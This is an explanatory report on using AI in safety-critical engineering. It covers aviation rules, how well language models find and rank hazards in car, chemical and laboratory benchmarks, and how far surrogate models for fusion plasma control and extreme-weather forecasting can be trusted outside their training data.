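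These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For the uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

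For aviation, the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA is writing the detailed requirements. Its November 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in service. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

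EASA's position on tools is close to the distinction between advice, checked work and unchecked work. A tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. For AI systems on board aircraft or in air traffic control, EASA wants evidence that each one performs its intended function within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Safety engineers ask for nearly the same thing, although *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, points out that developers have had little guidance on how to define that domain.

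The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Meanwhile, EASA is preparing for more automation, and in June 2026 it opened a consultation on guidance for systems that could operate with nobody present (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or issued a second, which will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

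## Can AI find hazards and rank them correctly?

Engineers can try AI on hazard analysis at little risk by running a language model alongside their own analysis and comparing the hazards each one finds. Researchers have done this since 2023, and there is now some evidence on whether the models find the right hazards and can tell the serious ones from the rest.

### Two ways to search for hazards

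The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in the early 1970s. A team of specialists goes through a plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if each quantity, such as flow, pressure or temperature, deviated from its intended value. The team uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of applying the guide words "too much" to the flow through a valve. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and safeguards.

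A HAZOP of a plant with 50 sections, four quantities and four guide words raises 800 questions. Elhosary (2024) lists known gaps in the method. A team can overlook a hazard that no guide word suggests, and it considers single events instead of combinations. At Three Mile Island, the damage came from a stuck valve combined with a misleading light.

STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, grew out of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with inadequate control rather than a broken part. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, take it, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Then they look for what could cause each unsafe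 action. At Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency water while the relief valve was open was an unsafe control action, and the misleading indicator light was one of its causes.

Both methods consist largely of working through a checklist with a good knowledge of the system, which should suit a language model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that models given STPA's checklist were effective at exploring different problems systematically. But this is little evidence that the results are complete, or that a model can judge how much each problem matters.

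### A test on 3,000 cases from the car industry

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can find hazards and rank them correctly, using records from real engineering projects. Carmakers follow the ISO 26262 standard, under which engineers describe each hazardous event and rate it on three scales. Exposure is how often drivers meet the situation, severity is how badly it could hurt someone, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A need only ordinary quality management.

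All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force the driver did not ask for. The cases differ in road, weather, speed, distance and the other people present. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked through 1,000 of the cases. For each case, a model received the facts of the situation and three similar cases with the engineers' answers. It had to describe the event and the people at risk, then rate the risk. Each model did this twice, once answering directly and once with an instruction to write out its reasoning first.

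Wu and colleagues scored the descriptions with another language model, whose scores on a sample of 180 closely tracked those of certified engineers. The models that wrote the descriptions scored between 0.68 and 1.00 out of 1 at naming who was at risk, but at most 0.200 at matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold. Their descriptions were plausible, as Wu and colleagues say, but often left out the details on which the risk depends.

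In one case, the engineers wrote that the car surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead. The slope matters because a car gains speed on it and takes longer to stop. However, the scenario Wu and colleagues published doesn't mention a slope. If the model's input didn't either, the low score is partly due to missing information.

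The ratings were poor. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives each risk level a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. Each score combines the share of that level's cases that the model finds and the share of its answers at that level that are right. Averaging makes a rare level count as much as a common one, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. For example, if 60% of cases need no special measures and the rest are at levels A, B and C, a model that always answers "no special measures" is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

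| Result for the risk level | Direct answer | Reasoning written out first |
|---|---|---|
| Best macro-F1 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 0.247 (Qwen3.5-122B) |
| Best share of correct answers | 41.5% (GPT-5.5) | 53.3% (Qwen3.5-122B) |
| Cases at levels A to C dismissed as needing no special measures, all models | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| Cases at level C dismissed in the same way, all models | 10.8% | 39.2% |

Writing out their reasoning made at least six of the nine models more accurate, but together the models dismissed real risks almost three times as often. Both changes probably happened because the models gave the most common answer more often. Someone who looked only at accuracy might therefore choose the more dangerous way of using the models. Written reasoning also helped eight of the nine models estimate how quickly the car must deal with the fault before it causes harm.

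In their direct answers, all nine models got more than half of the levels wrong, but together they dismissed only about 15% of the real risks. Most of their errors must therefore have been ratings that were too high or confusions between levels A, B and C.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. For example, the rules gave the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise based severity on the difference in speed. The rules scored 0.171, below the best model but above five of the 18 combinations of model and instruction. On controllability alone, they beat 13 of the 18.

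SAFARI covers only one type of malfunction and has no cases at level D, so it doesn't show how often a model would dismiss the worst hazards. It also lacks a proper human baseline. The 90% agreement came from engineers reviewing existing analyses, which is easier than rating hazards from the bare facts, as the models had to. Engineers doing the models' task would presumably agree less often, though it's hard to believe that certified engineers would dismiss two real risks in five.

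### One misjudgement about the driver

The ISO 26262 table shows why a single wrong rating matters. Take an event with the highest severity, class 3, in a situation that drivers meet very often, exposure class 4. The level then depends only on how well people can avoid the harm:

| Controllability | Resulting level |
|---|---|
| Class 3: difficult or impossible to control | D |
| Class 2: normally controllable | C |
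| Class 1: simply controllable | B |

The crash is equally severe in all three rows, and the danger of it is equally likely to arise. If an analyst wrongly judges that drivers can easily cope, the level drops from D to B. The level determines the safety requirements, so the engineers then design and test the car to a weaker standard. Even if they do that work perfectly, the car may not be safe enough.

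If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs no special measures. Two errors can therefore cancel out, for instance if a model rates exposure one class too high and severity one class too low, but more often errors make the level wrong. If a model rated each factor correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only about half the time.

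Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the model rated a hazard too high. A car is slowing down at an urban intersection at 40 kilometres an hour, and a person is crossing 33 metres ahead, when the car starts to drive forward by itself. The engineers rated this simply controllable, which makes it level B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but rated the hazard difficult or impossible to control, which made it level D. At that speed the car needs about three seconds to reach the person, and the driver is already braking. Wu and colleagues think the model focused on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the time available to prevent it.

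Overrating hazards is the safer mistake, but a carmaker that treated every event as level D would spend its engineers' time on hazards that a driver can easily avoid, leaving less time for the others.

### Chemical plants and control systems

SAFARI's models had a form to fill in, whereas a HAZOP team has to decide which deviations are worth recording. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% on a measure of similarity, but only between 19% and 37% of the scenarios in their worksheets were valid.

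The two results are compatible because using the right vocabulary raises a similarity score. A row about high pressure after a valve closes can closely resemble the expert's row and still have the wrong valve. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, between 6 and 13 of them would be valid.

The models also suggested mostly procedural safeguards, such as instructions for staff, which engineers generally regard as weak. A better analysis would have suggested more changes to the equipment. Two of the models in this 2026 study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, so the study's figures may understate what newer models can do.

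The cheapest model in Lee and colleagues' study produced each worksheet for about one US cent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 rows in 20 minutes. If an engineer needs three minutes to check each row, checking them all takes ten hours. Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, so Liang and Sin had few industrial worksheets to compare their results with. They relied instead on experts' opinions of the output and on comparisons between versions of the system.

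STPA has the same problem. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) notes that the literature contains no structured set of STPA results. Its method checks each proposed item with several independent queries to a model, which removes false entries while lowering the chance of discarding a true one.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own, along with a related method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers, but neither model followed up on its own earlier output or treated the system as a whole. STPA is meant to find interactions that an analyst will miss by considering each action in isolation.

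Results from before 2025 are dated, but they show where the work started. In Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts judged ChatGPT's answers about the hazards of a water heater. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that 64% of those answers contained useful information. Siddique also cites a finding by Charalampidou and colleagues that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much as they could of the analysis that carmakers do under ISO 26262, but still considered expert review crucial.

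The most favourable result comes from *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2023). They used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. The results were inadequate without human intervention, but they concluded that a carefully designed collaboration between people and the model could outperform human experts. In this study, the outcome depended on how people and the model divided the work, even though the model was weak by today's standards.

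### Medical devices and laboratories

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering to assess how useful the models would be for medical devices. The recurring faults were missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions, weak countermeasures and poorly supported risk scores. Of the 90 papers, 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them, and 38 relied mainly on carefully worded instructions to a model. Few dealt with medical devices directly.

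Medical devices are a hard case because the harm depends on the patient and the ward as well as the machine. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Its analysts have to consider broken parts, software faults, a rushed nurse entering the wrong dose, a misleading alarm, and a patient unusually sensitive to the drug. Much of the knowledge about such events is in the manufacturer's complaint files and test reports, which a model has probably never had access to.

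They therefore propose a system that retrieves the manufacturer's own documents, links every suggested hazard to the evidence for it, flags weak evidence and records what the expert decided. Engineers would use this material to make the decision about safety themselves. They also outline a test that compares the system's results with expert analyses of unpublished or newly built cases, since a model may have learned the answers to published ones during training. This concern applies to many of the studies they reviewed, but it applies less to SAFARI, whose cases come from companies' internal records.

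Laboratory safety is better documented. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories, with answers checked by experts. The 19 models tested were of the GPT-4o and o3-mini generation, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none covered more than 70% of what the experts expected.

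The models' omissions are more informative than their total scores. On average, the models covered 70% of the most common hazards, but only 53% of the ways someone might do the work improperly and 56% of the most likely accidents. In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o kept mentioning the risk of fire but left out burns from hot containers or spilled solvent and illness from breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly saw models focus on the dramatic hazard and neglect the others.

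The scoring favoured long answers, because a model gained credit for each expected hazard it listed and lost nothing for wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, came first with 68%, partly because it wrote the longest lists. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A laboratory would also care about the wrong entries, because someone has to read them.

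Giving the models passages from official safety manuals made most of them worse, possibly because the general advice distracted them from the details of the scenario. Training on some of the benchmark's own cases worked better, bringing a small model, Llama-3-8B, close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at finding hazards. The shortage of published analyses again makes this hard to do elsewhere.

### How well experts agree with each other

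A model's score depends on the experts it is compared with, and experts often disagree. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers will draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail, and that the disagreement is legitimate. The correct severity rating also depends on where people use a machine. If a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the risk is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Before a product is in use, no one can confirm that its list of hazards is complete.

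A model could therefore differ from the reference answer and still be reasonable. *SAFARI* reduces this problem by testing ratings under one standard, with engineers who had practised applying it to the same kind of case. A fairer test would give the same cases to several engineers who had not seen them, then check whether the model differs from the engineers more than they differ from each other.

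*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes close to this for a different kind of risk. The Delphi method collects estimates from a panel of experts, who can then revise them. The paper replaced the people with simulated experts run by a language model and compared the results with those of two human panels that had estimated risks connected with a series of hacking tasks. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from those of one human panel, closer than the two human panels were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, on average almost 13 points from the same panel's, but ranked the tasks in the same order. The study with the human estimates came out after both models' training data cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised it.

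This is evidence that models can estimate some risks about as well as people. It doesn't contradict *SAFARI*, because the tasks differ. Panel members estimate probabilities on a continuous scale, where a small error changes little, but in ISO 26262 an error of one class can change the requirements for a whole system. The human estimates may also be wrong, since nobody has observed the true risks, so a model's agreement with a panel shows only that it makes similar judgements.

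*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also compared models with experts, using five models' risk ratings on 18 cybersecurity questions. On average, senior and specialist professionals rated the risks higher than the models did. Opus 4.1 erred in the opposite direction in the Delphi study, so engineers can't correct every model's ratings by adding the same fixed margin. They would have to measure each model's bias on each kind of task.

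### What an extra hazard is worth

A model that ranks hazards badly can still be useful for finding them. In an invented example, engineers list 90 of a plant's 100 hazards. A model then lists 200 possible hazards, of which 60 are real, and 57 of those are already on the engineers' list. At three minutes per item, the engineers spend ten hours checking the model's list and find three hazards that would otherwise have had no safeguard. This is worth the time for a plant that could kill people. The model misses 40 real hazards, but this does no harm as long as the engineers made their own list first.

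Ranking differs from finding hazards because a bad ranking can remove hazards the engineers already knew about. If they let a model sort their list and worked only on the hazards it marked as real risks, then with error rates like those in *SAFARI* they would miss 15 of every 100 real risks, or 41 if they had asked the model to write out its reasoning. They could limit the damage by letting the model only raise ratings. An engineer would then have to recheck every case the model raised, and with the models in *SAFARI*, many of those checks would be unnecessary.

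Companies may stop keeping the engineers' own list of hazards, mainly to save effort. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a tool that turns a short description of a system into requirements, which people review, and then suggests hazards. On a limited manufacturing example, it found better hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than the one experts made alone. A company that added the tool to its workshop would probably get a longer list of hazards. If it replaced the workshop to save effort, its list would be shorter, and the tool would introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives the example of a report that goes out with errors still in it.

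Better models could change these results, and published tests always lag behind the latest releases. GPT-5.5 was among the most recent models in any of these comparisons, and developers have released stronger ones since. Engineers can use SAFARI to check whether newer models rank hazards better, at least for one malfunction in cars. Chemical plants and medical devices have no public equivalent yet, and building one would require companies to share their hazard analyses.

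## Can AI simulations be trusted beyond what has been tested?

Once engineers have listed a hazard, they have to work out how a design would behave if it happened. Physical tests are often expensive or dangerous, and a detailed simulation using physical equations can take days. A surrogate model, trained to imitate the simulation or the experiment, gives an answer almost at once. For safety work, it also has to be accurate in conditions that nobody has tested, because many serious accidents happen in those conditions.

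### How a surrogate model works and where it goes wrong

To build a surrogate, engineers run the slow simulation or experiment many times under different conditions and record the inputs and outputs. They then train a neural network to reproduce the outputs from the inputs, and test it on runs they held back from training.

A detailed simulation divides space and time into small pieces and solves equations for each one. A trained network instead does a fixed, fairly small amount of arithmetic. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) put the speedup for weather forecasts at 10,000 to 100,000 times, which would cut an hour of computing to less than half a second.

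The training data don't determine what a surrogate network will predict outside the recorded conditions. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off 1 kilowatt of heat at 100°C, and the heat doubles with every 10°C. Engineers record it at 100, 110, 120 and 130°C, and the network learns to join the four points with straight lines. Within that range, its error never exceeds about 6%. Above 130°C it extends the last line, so it predicts 16 kilowatts at 150°C, when the true figure is 32, and 20 at 160°C, when the true figure is 64. Tests run only between 100 and 130°C would not reveal these errors.

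Average scores can hide large errors on extreme cases even when the test data include some of them. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors were five times as large at those points as elsewhere, its average error would rise by only 2%.

### What people hope to do in software

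Engineers hope to make their dangerous mistakes in simulations, where nobody is at risk. They could cut off a simulated reactor's cooling a million times, with a different combination of valves failing each time. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company building a fusion machine called SPARC, are attempting something similar with a fast plasma simulator called TORAX. According to OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Partners with Google DeepMind*, Google said that TORAX would run millions of virtual experiments before anyone switched SPARC on.

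Researchers can also simulate disasters that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes in its starting conditions that would make it behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. They found a version that followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which generally means a stronger storm. Emergency planners could rehearse for such a storm, and developers could train other models on it, but it is only as believable as the weather model that produced it.

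Engineers could then search for safer designs, trying thousands on the surrogate for every one they build. But the search tends to pick designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true strength of 100, and the surrogate's estimates are off by about 5 in either direction at random. The top-scoring design will score about 116 but be no stronger than the rest. The problem is worse when the search ranges far from the training data, where the surrogate's errors are larger. The top-scoring designs therefore need a real test or a detailed simulation before anyone relies on them.

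### Shaping a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers have gone furthest in testing what an AI learned in simulation on a dangerous machine. The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the centre of the Sun. If the plasma escapes control, it suddenly collapses. This is called a disruption, and it mainly threatens the machine itself. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, could suffer irreversible damage from only a few disruptions, so its operators can't learn by trial and error.

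Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to run all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. All the trials took place in a simulator that solves physical equations for the currents in the machine and for the balance between the magnetic force and the plasma's pressure. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once.

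Three precautions helped the network work on the real machine. The team added realistic delays and noise to the simulated sensors and power supplies. They varied properties of the plasma that nobody can measure directly, such as its electrical resistance, over ranges taken from past experiments, so the network had to work across those ranges. They also penalised the network whenever it steered the plasma into conditions that the simulator is known to model badly.

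They then ran it on TCV without further adjustment. For a basic sequence of changes, they thought it reasonable to aim for errors of at most 2 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 5 kiloamperes (kA) in its current. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) in that sequence and in four harder experiments.

| Experiment on TCV | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of position and shape changes | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
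| Tall, narrow plasma that quickly becomes unstable | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Reversed D-shape ("negative triangularity") | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over more places | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

The team also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that a controller can learn a hard task entirely in simulation. But the task was easier because the simulator used equations that physicists trust, and the network learned to stay in conditions where those equations work well. An accident can push a machine out of those conditions, whatever its controller has learned.

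### Avoiding an instability in DIII-D

Tearing instability, the leading cause of disruptions, is harder to simulate. It starts when magnetic field lines in the plasma break and reconnect, and calculating when that will happen takes too long to be useful during an experiment. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a surrogate on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. From the plasma's state and the machine's settings, it predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of a tear, called "tearability", on a scale from 0 to 1.

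They then used the surrogate as the practice ground for a controller, which could change the heating power and the shape of the plasma. High pressure is good for fusion but can also cause tears, so the score for each step was

- the normalised pressure, if the predicted tearability *T* was below a threshold *k*
- *k* − *T*, a negative number or zero, otherwise.

With the threshold *k* at 0.5, a pressure of 2.2 and a tearability of 0.4 would score 2.2, while a pressure of 2.5 and a tearability of 0.6 would score −0.1. So the controller learned to raise the pressure until the tearability was just below *k*.

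On DIII-D, a plasma held at a pressure of 2.3 by an ordinary controller developed a large tear after 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. Seo and colleagues then tried the AI with three values of the threshold *k*. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end, though at 0.7 the controller allowed a high tearability that never came down.

The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. A large instability appeared after 5.5 seconds. The surrogate predicted it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the heating power further. But the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason, and the training had not included this limit. The prediction was right, but the plasma was lost because the training environment differed from the real machine in a detail unrelated to plasma physics.

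In another run, the team added a type of heating not used in the earlier runs. The machine then lost control of the plasma current, which the AI did not cause. Tearability jumped above the threshold and the AI quickly lowered it, but the plasma later disrupted because the current was too low.

Before the AI took over that day, the plasma had disrupted in every run but one, and afterwards it disrupted in only two. That is encouraging, but there were few runs, and conditions changed between them. The plasma's survival is better evidence than the tearability figures, which come from the surrogate itself.

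A bigger difficulty is that Seo and colleagues' surrogate was trained on experiments in which tears occurred. ITER cannot tolerate tears as DIII-D can, so a surrogate for ITER will have to rely on data from other machines, physical theory or gentle early runs, and then predict conditions that none of those machines or runs reached.

### Fusion control in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly widened the range of machines and tasks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a controller trained in simulation is robust within the range of conditions it was trained on, and still works outside that range but less precisely. In August 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* described a learned controller that holds the plasma at the right height. In simulation it was about as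 accurate as the existing controller and used its coils less. A simple standard correction helped to make up for remaining differences between the simulator and the machine, and the team then ran the controller on the real tokamak.

The Princeton researchers have built a system called PACMAN, which runs several learned models together on DIII-D. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports five successful experiments and a control cycle of about 20 milliseconds, whereas a focused human operator needs seconds. Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* reports that one of PACMAN's models predicted a tear 200 milliseconds ahead, early enough to prevent it. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) explains that threshold rules, which follow physicists' understanding of tears, then decide where to aim the microwave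 heating. The learned part only predicts, and the rules that act on its prediction are deliberately simple, so engineers can read them.

SPARC should be a harder test, because nobody has ever run it. In October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* reported that the startup expected to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. If its plasmas then behave as the virtual experiments predicted, that will be much better evidence that simulations can be trusted in untested conditions than another success on a tokamak with decades of records.

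### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can remove extreme events from the training data and then test the model on them. Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI model trained on global weather records for 1979 to 2015. Strong tropical storms have very low air pressure at the centre, so they deleted every record in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. They also prepared other versions of the data for comparison, and trained five copies of the model on each of the five versions.

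The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. For each storm, the five copies each made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 255.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All records | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
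| Strong storms removed only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic | Storms strengthened, often to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, shows how badly AI weather models can fail on strong storms if they haven't trained on any. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day. Almost all forecasts by models that had trained on strong storms reached Category 5. All forecasts by models without that training showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. These models were as good as the others at predicting ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm paths, so a standard evaluation would have rated them equally highly.

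An AI simulation can sometimes handle a case that is new to a place if it has learned from the same mechanism elsewhere. One weather model that had never trained on a strong storm in the Western Pacific could still forecast one there, because it had learned from storms in other tropical waters that work the same way. Training on strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure falls just as low, because temperature differences between air masses drive them, while heat from condensing water drives tropical storms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes how two AI models forecast Dubai's rain of April 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data.

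### Newer weather models

Researchers disagree about whether AI models are generally worse than physics-based models at predicting extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the weather broke a local record from 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records (one event can count at many grid points). The leading European physics-based model beat three AI models on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model had a soft upper limit near the worst case in its training data. The physics-based model's errors grew much less.

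Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such comparisons are unfair because the AI models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error. A model trained this way does best by predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 44°C are equally likely, it predicts 40°C and misses the extreme, even though it has learned that the extreme is possible. Newer probabilistic models produce many forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found that these models beat the European physics ensemble on record heat in all regions and at all forecast lengths they considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

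Newer models are clearly better at forecasting cyclones but still imperfect. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, a probabilistic model from Google DeepMind, located about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025 more accurately than the physics ensemble did, though the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a database of past cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, strength and size were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. The model can also produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time, which makes them more likely to include a rare outcome.

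These results weaken the claim that AI forecasts fail at extremes, but they don't overturn Sun and colleagues' experiment. The newer models had strong cyclones in their training data, and a heat record in one place may be an ordinary temperature in another. Many severe weather events are similar to others somewhere on Earth, but there may be nothing similar to the first serious accident in a new kind of reactor.

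### Keeping the physics in nuclear fuel

One way to avoid this problem is to keep the physics calculations and use AI for the supporting work. The University of Wyoming and the Idaho National Laboratory are using this approach to study heat flow in nuclear fuel, with a grant of $906,382 from the US Department of Energy. Heat flow matters for safety because fuel that conducts heat badly gets hotter at its centre and comes closer to melting.

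Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, told Cowboy State Daily that a large language model will link existing physics programs, pass data from one to the next and catch common errors, but won't invent new physics or methods. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows, and a person checks the results before anyone uses them. The project aims to reduce the need for slow, costly physical experiments and to make licensing easier.

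In this arrangement, a mistake by the language model would be something like a wrong unit or a file from the wrong run, which a person can find by repeating the step. The predictions about hot fuel still come from established programs, whose limits nuclear engineers have studied for years. The AI does not extend those limits, so the programs still need experiments in conditions where nobody has compared them with real fuel. The AI makes the work faster, which would let the team run more cases and look for weak points more thoroughly.

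The project's small uses of AI could also expand, and Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who follows nuclear development in her own time, asked what would prevent that. An obvious next step would be to replace the slowest physics program with a surrogate trained on its results, but the project would then face the extrapolation problem that it now avoids.

### Could prediction replace dangerous biological experiments?

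Avoiding experiments is most desirable in biology, where laboratory staff can infect themselves and an escaped organism can spread. If a model could predict which drugs work against a dangerous virus, researchers would not have to grow the virus to test every drug.

But biology lacks the equations that make weather and plasma simulations work, and nobody can yet simulate a whole human body, as Dickson pointed out. Biological models therefore must learn mostly from laboratory results, with little physics to rely on in new cases. Zhang and colleagues list protein fitness prediction, which estimates how well altered versions of a protein will work, among the fields where researchers have found that neural networks extrapolate badly.

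Researchers therefore still need laboratory experiments, including failed ones, to supply the training data. They also have to test a sample of the model's predictions, especially those least like the training data. They can do some of this work with safer materials, such as single proteins or harmless relatives of a virus. But a model trained only on harmless relatives has to predict how the dangerous virus behaves, much as FourCastNet had to predict Category 5 storms from weaker ones.

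The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how people use it. Suppose researchers have 1,000 possible drugs and test only the 50 that a model ranks as most promising. They do 95% less hazardous laboratory work, and if the model overlooks a good drug, they lose only that drug. Now suppose they have 1,000 unknown samples, ten of them dangerous, and the model flags nine. If they treat the rest as safe, the tenth goes to an ordinary laboratory without special protection. Prediction can already sensibly replace experiments in the drug search, since the selected drugs still go through real tests. It is much further from replacing experiments that check whether something is harmless.

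### Warnings that a model is out of its range

People could accept a surrogate with limits if it had a reliable alarm for when it reached them. The simplest method is to compare each new input with the training data. Seo and colleagues did this for their DIII-D experiments and found that the plasmas were neither too close to the centre of the training data nor too far out. Checking the range of each measurement catches one that is too high, but can easily miss a new combination of normal values. The controller Seo and colleagues used reads 165 numbers at a time, and each can be normal even if the combination has never occurred before.

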